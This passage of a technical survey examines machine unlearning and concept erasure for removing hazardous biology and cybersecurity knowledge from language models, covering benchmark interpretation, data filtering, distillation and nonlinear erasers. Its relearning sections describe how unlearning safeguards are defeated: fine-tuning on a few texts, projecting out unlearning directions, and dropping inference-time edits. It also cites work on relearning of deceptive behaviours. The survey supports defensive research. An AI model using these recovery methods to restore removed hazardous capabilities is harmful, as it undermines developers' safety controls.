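| Gated redirection | Turani and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | not reported | 43.10 → 26.47 | 58.90 → 58.05 |

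Comparisons between papers are unreliable because RMU's results vary even on the same model. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that RMU reduced Zephyr-7B to 28.8% on WMDP-Bio and left MMLU at 56.9%. In the table, RMU did much worse on both. Wang, Liu and colleagues focused their MMLU test on subjects close to biology and cybersecurity, which may explain part of the MMLU difference but not the WMDP-Bio difference. The settings chosen for RMU probably also matter, so narrowly beating RMU is weak evidence that a projection helps.

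### What happens when the knowledge is easier to separate

All of these methods work best when hazardous and harmless knowledge occupy different parts of the model. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) reports that unlearning gets harder as the examples to be forgotten and the examples to be kept overlap more in a model's activations. But the comparison used different examples at different levels of overlap, so other differences between the examples could have contributed to the result.

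Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied the model instead. They trained six language models of 254 million parameters on the same English Wikipedia text and chose biology as the knowledge to remove. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 nonlinear units for biology. During one phase of training, biology articles changed only these parts, and the model processed a tenth of the other articles with these parts switched off. This phase took up 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training, depending on the model.

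Longer phases produced models whose activations for biology and other text were further apart on three measures, with the largest increase between 40% and 60%. Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model and compared the damage on other text once the average prediction loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With RMU and with a method that trains the model to predict biology badly, the damage was about a quarter as large in the best-separated models as in the ordinary model. With the third method, which pushes the weights away from their starting values, the damage was only 1.3 times as large in the ordinary model as in the best-separated models, and the difference was within the margin of error.

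The benefit was less consistent for medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are close to biology and which the unlearning methods did nothing to protect. A developer removing hazardous biology would worry most about damaging these subjects. Again, the method that trains the model to predict biology badly did about a quarter as much damage in the best-separated models, but RMU showed no clear pattern.

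Separation may not fully explain the result, because the special training also concentrates biology in a few weights, which could make it easier to remove even if the activations overlapped as much as before. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't change separation alone. They tested three methods, none of which was a projection, and measured prediction loss rather than answers to hazardous questions. Still, the result fits the mathematics of null-space projection, which allows forgetting only along directions that harmless text hardly uses. It also suggests that developers could make later removal easier by training models differently, but that option isn't available for existing models.

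### What a low WMDP score means

A WMDP score is easier to interpret after correcting for guessing. If a model knows the answers to a share *q* of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, its expected score is *q* + (1 − *q*)/4, so

*q* = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

By this estimate, the null-space adapters reduced the share of biology questions that Zephyr-7B could answer from 53% to 16%. In the better of the two RMU results, the share fell to 5%. Gemma 2 2B could answer only about 17% of the cybersecurity questions before any edit, so there was little to remove. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions (*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, 2025), so guessing would usually score between 22.6% and 27.4%, and small differences between scores near 25% are not meaningful.

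If the model's MMLU score stays about the same, a score in that range is good evidence that someone who asks the edited model directly will learn little about the tested subject. The effect may extend to more dangerous material. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after CUT.

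A low WMDP score is evidence of selective removal only if the MMLU score stays high, because a broken model also scores 25% on WMDP. In tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues, training Zephyr-7B to get worse at predicting hazardous text lowered its average WMDP score to 24.5%, but its MMLU score also fell, to 24.3%.

Even if MMLU performance is intact, a low score on hazardous questions doesn't show whether the knowledge was deleted or only blocked. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) argues that scores can collapse while a model's internal features remain largely intact. Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in models edited with CUT by training linear probes on their activations to pick the correct answer. The probes did only slightly better than chance. But CUT disrupts the activations on these questions, so a probe could fail even if the weights still held the answers. Further training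 tests more directly whether the knowledge remains in the weights.

Li and colleagues recognized that some components of a cyberweapon also have ordinary uses, and wrote their questions about components that are mainly offensive. A low score therefore doesn't show whether a model still knows about the harmless components, as a useful model must. This gap matters especially when the hazard comes from combining components.

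## Recovery attacks and relearning

Relearning can show whether unlearning has deleted knowledge or only blocked it. If fine-tuning on a few examples brings back facts that the examples don't contain, the weights must have held those facts all along.

The results of recovery attacks and relearning can be hard to interpret in a language model because nobody can identify the weights that store a given fact. It is easier to start with networks small enough to read.

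### Unlearning one clause of a known formula

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks on formulas made of AND-clauses. A typical formula has 16 true-or-false inputs and four clauses. Each clause is a conjunction that holds when four particular inputs are all true, and the network should answer yes when at least one clause holds. Each clause's location is visible in the weights. Some first-layer units have large positive weights on the clause's inputs, while others suppress false positives.

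The researchers then unlearned one clause, or two in a few set-ups, using three methods. Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the target clause. The task-vector method trains a copy to do better on the clause, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original network's weights. Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the original only on the other clauses. They tuned each method so that the network stopped detecting the target clause but still detected as many of the others as possible.

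Finally, they fine-tuned each network for up to 60 epochs (passes through the data) and recorded how many it took for the network to detect the target clause 80% of the time again. The table gives the median number of epochs. The last column is the cosine distance between a clause's original weights and its weights after unlearning, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular directions.

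| Method | Trained on target clause | Trained on all clauses | Trained on other clauses only | Runs in which other clauses failed to restore it | Distance from original weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 | 54% | 0.000–0.002 |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 | 17% | 0.004–0.017 |
| Distillation | 17 | never | never | 100% | 0.989–1.013 |

Gradient ascent and task vectors barely changed the weights, so the clause remained in them. Training on only the other clauses restored it in 46% of runs after gradient ascent and 83% after task vectors, but never after distillation.

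The distilled network had never trained on the target clause, so its 17 epochs in the first column are roughly how long it takes to learn the clause from scratch. Compared with that, the knowledge left behind by gradient ascent saved only ten epochs. The more important difference appears when the target clause is missing from the training data.

Those results are for clauses with no inputs in common. When clauses shared inputs, training on the others restored the target in 83% of runs after gradient ascent and in every run after task vectors. Even distilled networks recovered it in 6% of runs. Hazardous combinations are presumably more like the shared case, since their ingredients also appear in many harmless combinations.

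Kodama's team also tested whether recovery was random drift or retraced the weight changes made during erasure. For each unit and clause, they measured the fraction of the weight change during fine-tuning that was parallel to the change from unlearning. After task-vector erasure, this fraction averaged between 0.91 and 1.00. They conclude that fine-tuning tends to restore the original encoding.

This measure probably overstates the support for the explanation of the recovery, though the recovery itself isn't in doubt. The measure ignores sign, so a change that extended the erasure would score as high as one that reversed it. The inputs to a clause also play identical roles, so most training will raise or lower their weights together, and any two such changes are parallel whatever caused them.

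None of the three methods was a projection eraser, but the algebra suggests what one would do. Suppose we fit LEACE to the first layer's outputs, with the target clause as the label. For a two-valued label, the edit is

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *u*(*q · x* − *m*)

where *u* points along the difference between the class means, *q* determines how far each activation moves, and *m* is the average of *q · x*. The output layer computes *v · x* plus a constant. Folding the edit into that layer changes its weights to

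*v′* = *v* − (*v · u*)*q*

and leaves the first-layer weights, which encode the clause, exactly as they were. Adding back the right multiple of *q*, a single number, undoes the change to *v*. Fine-tuning on the target clause should therefore restore it quickly. Training on the other clauses could restore it too, if the edit had made them harder to detect, because correcting that damage would push the weights back along *q*.

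### Why the largest changes come back first

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains fast relearning in language models through principal components, which are perpendicular directions in activation space ordered by how much the activations vary along them. In Llama 3.1 8B, a few dominant components accounted for most of the variation on the text to be forgotten. Unlearning changed the activations mainly along these components. Fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along the minor components.

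The simplest version of the mathematics needs only one layer. Suppose the layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix, and unlearning has added an error *D* to that matrix. Fine-tuning by gradient descent pushes the outputs back towards the originals, so the loss is the average of ½‖*Dx*‖². Its gradient is *D*Σ, where Σ is the average of *xx*ᵀ. If *v*ₖ is a principal component with variance σₖ² (taking the inputs to have mean zero), then Σ*v*ₖ = σₖ²*v*ₖ. The error along that component therefore shrinks at a rate proportional to σₖ². After *T* steps, the share restored is approximately

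1 − exp(−*c*σₖ²*T*)

for some constant *c*. Xiao's team reach the same formula for a language model by treating its activations as a linear function of small weight changes.

Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time fine-tuning has restored 99% of the change along the first, it has restored only 4.5% along the second. Similar reasoning shows that unlearning also concentrates its changes in the high-variance components, where fine-tuning can undo them fastest.

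A second argument is that dominant components tend to represent what texts have in common, such as their topic, so the gradients from different texts add up. Minor components represent details that differ between texts, so their gradients largely cancel.

If this account is right, fine-tuning on any text about the topic would tend to restore the difference in means that a topic eraser had deleted. If the erasure had been folded into the weights, that difference would be among the first things to return.

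The theory relies on the strong simplifying assumption that a training step on one text shifts the activations on every other text by the same amount in each direction. Better evidence comes from minor component unlearning (MCU), the remedy Xiao's team based on the theory. MCU removes the mean activation and the dominant components before calculating the unlearning loss, so training concentrates its changes in the minor components.

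They tested MCU with two unlearning losses, the one from RMU and MLP Breaking, which trains a layer's nonlinear units to give outputs perpendicular to their original ones. They also combined MCU with CIR, described earlier, which collapses directions common across texts before each update. After unlearning a full set of questions, they fine-tuned on 80% of it and tested on the rest, which shared little information with the training questions. The table gives percentage accuracy, and guessing would score 25%.

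| Method | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, relearned | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 27.9 | 47.6 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 32.2 | 39.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

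The original model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions and 64.0% on the biology questions. MCU had little effect by itself. With MLP Breaking, CIR caused most of the drop in relearned accuracy, and adding MCU brought that accuracy close to chance. General knowledge, as measured by MMLU, fell only slightly, from 65.1% to 64.7% after the cybersecurity edit and to 64.5% after the biology edit.

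Xiao's team emphasize the gap between the unlearned and relearned scores, which MCU cut from 17.0 to 5.7 points on cybersecurity. About half of that reduction comes from a higher unlearned score, because the model without MCU scored below chance before relearning. The fall in relearned accuracy, from 37.2% to 31.6%, is the fairer measure.

A control experiment supports the focus on dominant components. When the researchers instead removed the same number of middle-ranking or random directions, relearned accuracy on cybersecurity was 36.9% and 37.6% respectively, no real improvement over CIR alone. The role of the mean is less clear, because leaving it out raised relearned accuracy on biology from 26.4% to 35.4% but made almost no difference on cybersecurity.

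Suppose four features each appear independently in half of the hazardous texts. Each has a variance of 1/4, while their conjunction, present in one text in 16, has a variance of 15/256. If the model gives the conjunction its own, equally strong direction, Xiao and colleagues' formula implies that an edit to that direction should take about four times as long to undo as an edit to one feature. The extra time offers little protection if the four features are still readable, because fine-tuning can build a new circuit that reads them without repairing the old one.

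### What fine-tuning brings back in language models

By 2024, experiments had shown that relearning could reverse the standard unlearning methods. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) reports that fine-tuning unlearned models on some of the removed facts recovered 88% of the original accuracy on other removed facts that could not be guessed from the first set. The paper also suggests that a method can look more robust than it is when tested on facts taught shortly before unlearning, which is a reason for caution about benchmarks built on invented people.

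Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, studied a version of Zephyr-7B whose accuracy on WMDP-Bio had fallen from 64.4% to 29.9% after unlearning with RMU. Fine-tuning raised it to 62.4% with a handful of hazardous texts and to 61.6% with ten harmless biology texts. A model trained simply to refuse recovered to a similar degree, so unlearning gave little more protection against fine-tuning than refusal training did.

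Removing the directions that unlearning had introduced into the activations also recovered the knowledge, without changing any weights. This restored the RMU model to 64.7%, slightly above the original, because RMU had left the knowledge in place and only added noise, which the attack removed. Projection, the basic operation of linear erasure, can therefore undo unlearning as well as perform it. The same attack was less successful on a model unlearned with another method, reaching 45.1%.

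The nearest test of a projection under relearning comes from Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*. Their ablation method retrains Zephyr-7B so that its activations on hazardous text approach

*h* − *c*(*h · w*)*w*

where *h* is the original activation and *w* is a unit vector for a concept such as truthfulness. With *c* = 1 this is an orthogonal projection. The experiments used much larger values, 50 in the case of truthfulness, which reverse the component along *w* and greatly enlarge it. The concepts also had nothing to do with biology. So the method is a relative of linear erasure and not a direct trial of it.

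For comparison, an addition method retrains the model to add a fixed multiple of *w* instead. The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where the original model scored 63.9%.

| Method and vector | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on a few hazardous biology texts | After fine-tuning on a few hazardous cybersecurity texts | After removing directions introduced by unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
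| Ablation, truthfulness | 39.8 | 63.8 | 63.0 | 54.4 |
| Ablation, sentiment | 38.8 | 58.1 | 53.2 | 50.7 |
| Ablation, refusal | 48.3 | 61.5 | 61.6 | 60.6 |
| Addition, random | 26.8 | 59.0 | 58.1 | 62.8 |
| Addition, truthfulness | 29.7 | 25.3 | 34.3 | 62.8 |
| Addition, sentiment | 26.5 | 29.1 | 27.6 | 63.8 |
| Addition, refusal | 26.2 | 44.8 | 28.1 | 62.5 |

The ablation models recovered almost completely, and training on cybersecurity texts restored their knowledge of biology nearly as well as training on biology texts. The researchers had made the models unlearn both subjects together, so a single mechanism was probably blocking both, and disabling it for one subject also restored the other.

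Some of the addition models look robust to fine-tuning. The model using the truthfulness vector stayed near chance accuracy after training on the biology texts, but removing the directions introduced by unlearning restored its accuracy to 62.8%. Resistance to one attack is therefore weak evidence that knowledge is gone, since a developer who had tried only light fine-tuning would have wrongly concluded that this model had lost it.

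Fine-tuning on irrelevant encyclopedia text did not restore the unlearned knowledge in Dang and colleagues' experiments. Łucki's team reported recovery after fine-tuning on ten texts they call unrelated, but those texts came from WMDP's collection of harmless biology papers, which Dang's team count as relevant. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, do report almost complete recovery after training on unrelated data. The encyclopedia result may also depend on the set-up. The unlearning procedure had already trained the models to keep their activations unchanged on text from the same source, so further training on it had little to correct.

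Some apparent recovery of removed knowledge is general repair of a damaged model. *Beyond forgetting* reports that the ablation model for truthfulness scored 52.0% on MMLU after unlearning and 57.8% after fine-tuning on biology texts, close to the original 58.4%. In a more extreme case from *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), gradient ascent had badly damaged Zephyr-7B, and fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the removed knowledge by 16.5 points. The same fine-tuning raised its general accuracy from 26.3% to 54.5%, so general repair accounts for much of the gain on the removed knowledge.

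Across the four models in that evaluation, 16 unlearned versions regained more than five points. In three of the models, the methods with the best results before the attack allowed the most recovery after it. Ranking methods by WMDP score could therefore favour the edits that are easiest to reverse.

Defences are improving, at least against the attacks their developers test. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a training stage after unlearning, which reduced how much knowledge was recovered by fine-tuning on hazardous texts or ordinary instruction data, with a small loss of retained knowledge. Recovery still rose as the share of hazardous text in the fine-tuning data increased. *BLADE* (2026), another recent method, has strong results before an attack but also degrades under relearning.

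### Leaving a projection out, or training it away

Anyone with the weights can leave out an edit applied while the model runs, such as LEACE or INLP, however good its guarantee.

Adding or removing a concept vector at inference, without retraining, may not be selective. When Dang's team did this with their concept vectors at increasing strengths, WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or fell together. The retrained models did better because training applied the change only to hazardous text and held other activations in place.

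A developer can instead fold a projection into the weights. In a transformer this means editing the matrices that write to the activation. If *A* is one of them, the edit replaces it with

(*I* − *uq*ᵀ)*A* = *A* − *u*(*q*ᵀ*A*)

The difference, *u*(*q*ᵀ*A*), is a rank-one matrix, the product of a single column and a single row. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has almost 17 million entries, but 8,192 numbers are enough to specify this change, so fine-tuning has little to relearn. Ordinary training also doesn't keep the deleted direction empty, so any matrix that writes to the activation can write to that direction again.

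*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) compares edits kept in a separate adapter with edits merged into the weights. It studies deceptive behaviour rather than hazardous knowledge, and its edits weren't projections. After relearning on ten examples, the adapter version had already failed, while the merged edit still held, with the measured behaviour at 2% to 3%. Merging delayed relearning only briefly, since the rate for the merged edit was 88% after 25 examples.

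Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, describe a projection, folded into the model's weights, that resisted relearning better. Their method finds features of a concept in each layer's nonlinear units and removes the corresponding directions from those units' weights. A second step, EMBER, edits the embeddings, which are the model's initial vectors for tokens. The researchers reasoned that earlier methods leave knowledge in the embeddings, and that fine-tuning can use it to rebuild the rest.

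The tests used four-option questions on 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, the Second World War and cannabis. The original Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.4%. Its accuracy on the erased concept was 29.1% after both steps and 35% after relearning. With RMU, accuracy was lower after erasure, at 22.8%, but rose to 70% after relearning. Adding EMBER to RMU cut accuracy after relearning to 47%, which shows how much the embeddings had contributed to the recovery.

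This is the best evidence that an edit built on projections can resist fine-tuning. The edit removes several features, chosen for one concept at a time, from many layers, which is much more than deleting a single topic direction. It also reduced accuracy on similar subjects from 92.4% to 76.4%. Suslik and colleagues acknowledge that very narrow or rare concepts may not be well represented in the embeddings. Much hazardous knowledge is narrow, and a dangerous combination of ordinary words may have no tokens of its own to edit.

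Linear erasure is well suited to stopping one kind of attack. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (Ha, Park and Yoon, 2026) shows that in image classifiers, the activations of images from a forgotten class often remain clustered. An attacker can restore the class by averaging the activations of a few of these images and using the average as a classifier. If erasure gave every class the same mean activation, that average would approach the overall mean as the sample grew and carry no information about the class. The protection disappears once the attacker trains a nonlinear classifier.

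### Removal that lasts longer

Filtering hazardous text out of the training data avoids the problem, because the model never learns the knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. Their filter flagged any document with at least two terms from a list drawn from hazardous biology papers. The stricter version dropped all flagged documents, 8.42% of the main training set. A looser version used a small classifier to check flagged documents in the final phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

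The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats and showed no visible loss of unrelated abilities. O'Brien's team reports that earlier safeguards added after training rarely survive more than a few dozen steps, and that filtering beat the ones they tested by more than a factor of ten.

One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, is relevant to linear erasure because it aims to destroy all linearly encoded information about harmful text. It trains a model to make its activations on that text perpendicular to the original ones. Circuit breaking is among the most tamper-resistant methods in earlier comparisons, but it still left models far less resistant to tampering than a model that was never taught the knowledge.

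The training data of an existing model can no longer be filtered. Distillation after unlearning is the nearest substitute, and *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* describes an experiment that shows why it works. The researchers trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the originally bilingual one learned it much faster.

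They also trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model, and it learned Korean at nearly the same rate as the model that had never been trained on it. The two imitators gave almost the same outputs but differed in what their weights held, so no test of outputs alone could have predicted which one would recover Korean.

In practice a developer has no English-only model to copy. The researchers therefore unlearned the bilingual model by ordinary methods and trained a fresh network on its outputs, which again made relearning much slower. The benefit depends on how well the first model was unlearned. In an arithmetic version, where the models were to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division, RMU left accuracy at 62% on the skills to keep and 6.8% on the skills to lose. Another method left 80% and 1.3%. The network distilled from the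 RMU model resisted relearning less than the one distilled from the other model, but more than the RMU model itself.

Training a fresh network is expensive, so they developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights θ by mixing in random noise *N*,

θ′ = (1 − *α*)θ + *αβN*

and then repairs the model by distillation. With *α* = 0 the weights don't change, and with *α* = 1 nothing of the old model survives. At its strongest setting on the language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. It also slowed relearning on WMDP.

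The small networks that Kodama's team studied fit this pattern, since distillation was the only method after which other clauses almost never restored the target. Both lines of work suggest that lasting removal requires new weights, whereas a projection changes as few weights as possible. Distillation and linear erasure could be combined by using a linearly edited model as the teacher, so that the student's weights would never contain a separate edit that could be removed. None of these experiments tried this. Distillation would also transfer whatever the edited teacher could still express, including any combination of features that had survived the edit.

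### Rebuilding knowledge from what remains

A model can also deduce a removed fact from facts it was meant to keep. Relearning tests tend to exclude this by design. Deeb and Roger chose test facts that could not be guessed from the training facts, so their 88% recovery figure measures knowledge still stored in the model. A method could reduce that figure to zero and still leave the model able to deduce every hazardous fact.

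The earlier studies of an invented family and of Harry Potter are the most direct evidence that this happens. To block the deduction, a developer has to remove at least one premise from every possible derivation. If a fact has *r* derivations that share no premises, this requires deleting at least *r* other facts, all of which may be harmless. This helps explain why deleting supporting facts did so much damage to neighbouring knowledge in the Harry Potter experiment.

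When erasure blocks a derivation by removing one premise, relearning only has to restore that premise, which an ordinary textbook may contain. A company that screens customers' fine-tuning data for hazardous material would have no reason to reject text from such a book.

*Deep Ignorance* comes close to testing this with hazardous knowledge. The filtered models lacked certain facts but could still use them when O'Brien and colleagues supplied them in the prompt, as a search tool might. This doesn't show that the models could derive the dangerous information, because the prompt contained it. Adding circuit breaking helped against this attack, but no defence the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

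The filter kept documents with only one listed term in the training data without further review. A filtered model might therefore know many of the individual terms, and something about each, without having seen the documents that connect them. Whether a capable model could make those connections itself is a separate question from how well it resists fine-tuning.

The arithmetic experiment has the same gap. Slow relearning shows that the stored multiplication skill is gone, but it doesn't rule out the model working out the answer. Multiplication of whole numbers is repeated addition, so a model that can still add could reconstruct multiplication if it reasons well enough.

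A model can deduce only some of what follows from the facts it keeps after erasure, but models that reason better can deduce more. Erasing the same facts could therefore work on today's model and fail on a stronger successor, even if no one fine-tunes it.

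## Erasers built to stop nonlinear readers

LEACE equalizes only the class means, so it leaves combinations of features readable. An eraser could instead give the activations of every class exactly the same distribution, a condition called nonlinear guardedness. No classifier of any kind could then beat a constant guess, and nothing that later layers computed from those activations could depend on the label.

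Several groups have tried to achieve nonlinear guardedness, or at least get closer to it than LEACE does. They have mostly tested their methods on gender and race in short texts.

### Matching moments

A moment is the average of a product of coordinates. The first moments are the means, the second moments are averages such as E[*x*₁*x*₂] and E[*x*₁²], and each higher order adds one more coordinate to the product. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, extend LEACE's theorem to polynomial predictors of degree *N*, whose scores are weighted sums of products of up to *N* coordinates. If every class has the same moments up to order *N*, no such predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best constant predictor, for any convex loss. For cross-entropy loss, the converse also holds.

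The proof follows the one for linear predictors, except that the average score within a class now depends on higher moments as well as the mean. For a polynomial η it is

E[η(*X*) | *Z* = *i*] = *b* + Σ *A*ⱼ E[*X*ⱼ | *Z* = *i*] + Σ *A*ⱼₖ E[*X*ⱼ*X*ₖ | *Z* = *i*] + …

When the moments match, this average is the same for every class, so the polynomial does no better than a constant.

Setting *N* = 1 gives LEACE's theorem. Setting *N* = 2 covers the XOR example, where the activation is (*a*, *b*), the label is *ab*, and LEACE leaves the activations unchanged. E[*ab*] is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and an eraser that equalizes second moments would remove this difference.

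Quadratic erasure can fail when the label depends on three features together. Let *a*, *b* and *c* each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let the label be their product *abc*, known as their parity. The inputs with label +1 are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Each coordinate averages zero over these four points, and so does the product of any two different coordinates. Reversing the signs of these points gives the other class, which has the same averages. Quadratic erasure therefore changes nothing, and multiplying the three coordinates still gives the label.

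The same happens with any number of features. When the label is the parity of *k* features, any *k* − 1 of them are still independent coin flips once the label is known, so every moment below order *k* is the same in both classes. An eraser that matches only those moments has nothing to correct. Matching higher orders soon becomes impractical, because an activation with 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million second moments and more than 11 billion third moments.

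Parity is an extreme case, and low-order erasure does remove part of the signal of a conjunction.

### How quadratic erasure can backfire

Quirke and Belrose's quadratic eraser, QLEACE, gives every class the same mean and covariance with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations. Suppose activations have one coordinate and two equally common classes both have mean zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in class A and 3 in class B. The mean squared change is smallest when the common standard deviation is 2, the average of the two, so QLEACE doubles every activation in class A and multiplies every activation in class B by 2/3.

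QLEACE changes an activation of 1 to either 2 or 0.67 depending on its class, so whoever applies the edit must know the class, which LEACE does not require. Needing the class label makes QLEACE nearly useless as a safeguard, because a developer who could already tell which texts were hazardous could block them.

The edit can also add information about the label. Suppose all the original activations lie between −4 and 4. After the edit, class A can range from −8 to 8 but class B only from −2.67 to 2.67, so any value outside the narrower range must belong to class A. The means and variances match, but the higher moments now reveal the class. Images have the same problem, since pixel values have fixed limits.

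Quirke and Belrose tested this by training image classifiers to identify the object in each edited picture. The table gives the area under each network's learning curve for ten kinds of object. A larger area means the label was harder to learn.

| Network | Unedited | LEACE | Label-free quadratic eraser | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feedforward | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.68 |
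| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.08 |

QLEACE made learning much harder for the two simpler networks, but ConvNeXt learned the edited pictures far more easily than the originals. In the main experiments, both modern designs, ConvNeXt and Swin, learned slowly for about 16 passes through the data. Their loss then dropped sharply and ended lower than on unedited pictures. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring, which also occurred in some small feedforward networks on another set of pictures, so a network doesn't need an advanced design to find the traces that editing adds.

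Their label-free variant avoids the problem by editing every input the same way, whatever its label, so the edit can't add information about the label. It applies LEACE, finds the direction in which one class's covariance differs most from the average, deletes that direction and repeats. This leaves some of the quadratic information in place, and in most cases it slowed learning less than LEACE alone. Quirke and Belrose suspect that deleting the directions of highest variance happens to make the pictures easier to learn from. They advise caution with all the quadratic methods they tried.

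### Erasing in a larger feature space

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two activations are. Each kernel is equivalent to an ordinary dot product between longer vectors, whose entries are features calculated from the activations. For two activations *x* and *y* with two coordinates each, the kernel (1 + *x · y*)² corresponds to replacing each activation (*a*, *b*) with six features:

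1, √2 *a*, √2 *b*, *a*², *b*², √2 *ab*

The XOR label *ab* is a linear feature in this space, so a linear eraser can delete it there. But *a* and *b* remain, and a reader that multiplies them recovers the label. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) object more generally that linear erasure in a kernel's feature space protects only against readers that are linear in the same space.

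In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) delete the directions that have the greatest covariance with the label. Their kernel version, kSAL, does this in the kernel's feature space. Nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender from word vectors after the linear version had removed 30 directions. Removing two directions with kSAL lowered accuracy from 99.9% to 44.5% with a polynomial kernel and from 95.7% to 50.2% with a Gaussian one (guessing gives 50%). Shao and colleagues acknowledge that kSAL protects only against the kinds of nonlinearity that the chosen kernel captures.

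Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tested how far such protection extends. Their method, KCE, applies a kernel version of R-LACE, then uses a small neural network to translate the result back into an ordinary word vector. Before erasure, every classifier they tried predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy. After erasure, classifiers with the same kernel and settings as the eraser averaged 59% accuracy for polynomial kernels and 69% for Gaussian ones.

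Changing only the polynomial kernel's settings brought accuracy back to 98%. A neural network with one hidden layer predicted gender with 97% accuracy whichever kernel the eraser had used, and mixing several kernels gave no better protection. Some of this leakage may occur because the translation step is only approximate. But Ravfogel and colleagues were looking for a single feature space in which erasing gender would stop every reader from recovering it, and none of their kernels came close to providing one.

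### Measuring every kind of dependence

Akbari and colleagues use kernels differently in their own method, Obliviator. Instead of erasing within the kernel's feature space, it uses kernels to measure how much the edited activation and the label depend on each other in any way at all. The measure is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For a sample of *n* inputs, let *K* be the table of similarities between every pair of activations and *L* the table of similarities between their labels. The estimate is

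HSIC ≈ trace(*KHLH*) / *n*²

where *H* is a matrix that subtracts averages from the rows and columns. HSIC is large when inputs with similar activations tend to have the same label. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, its true value is zero only if the activation and the label are statistically independent, which is nonlinear guardedness.

HSIC can detect the parity of any number of features, which matching moments up to a fixed order cannot do. Let *q* be the Gaussian similarity of two inputs that differ in one feature, and let the similarity of two labels be their product. The HSIC of *k*-feature parity is then

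((1 − *q*) / 2)*ᵏ*

This HSIC value shrinks quickly as *k* grows. With *q* = 1/2, it is 1/16 for two features but about one in a million for ten. An estimate from 10,000 inputs would be around one in ten thousand even if the label were independent of the activation, which would hide the parity of ten features. Zero HSIC guarantees independence only when computed over the whole population, and a developer has only a sample.

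An eraser that minimized HSIC alone could succeed by making every activation the same. Obliviator therefore also tries to keep useful information, and alternates between two steps:

1. It trains a small neural network, the encoder, to lower the HSIC between its output and the label to be erased. The same training raises the HSIC between the output and whatever is worth keeping: the original activation, the current version of it, and the labels for a useful task such as predicting professions, if the developer has them.
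2. It looks for functions of the encoder's output that correlate strongly with the information worth keeping and don't correlate with any function of the erased label that the kernel allows. The values of these functions become the encoder's input in the next round.

Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on activations from BERT, GPT-2 and two larger language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The concepts to erase were gender in biographies and race in tweets, with dialect or neighbourhood used as a proxy for the writer's race. After each round, they trained several nonlinear classifiers and reported the highest accuracy. On BERT's activations, Obliviator reduced this close to the accuracy of always guessing the same class, while the best earlier method stayed 8 to 14 percentage points above that baseline.

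Erasure did more damage when the sample was skewed. One test varied the share of tweets from each racial group among the happy and the sad ones. Removing race lowered accuracy at telling happy tweets from sad ones, and the drop grew as the split approached 80% to 20%. Examples of hazardous text are likely to be skewed too, since they come from a few specialist sources.

### Matching distributions with a projection

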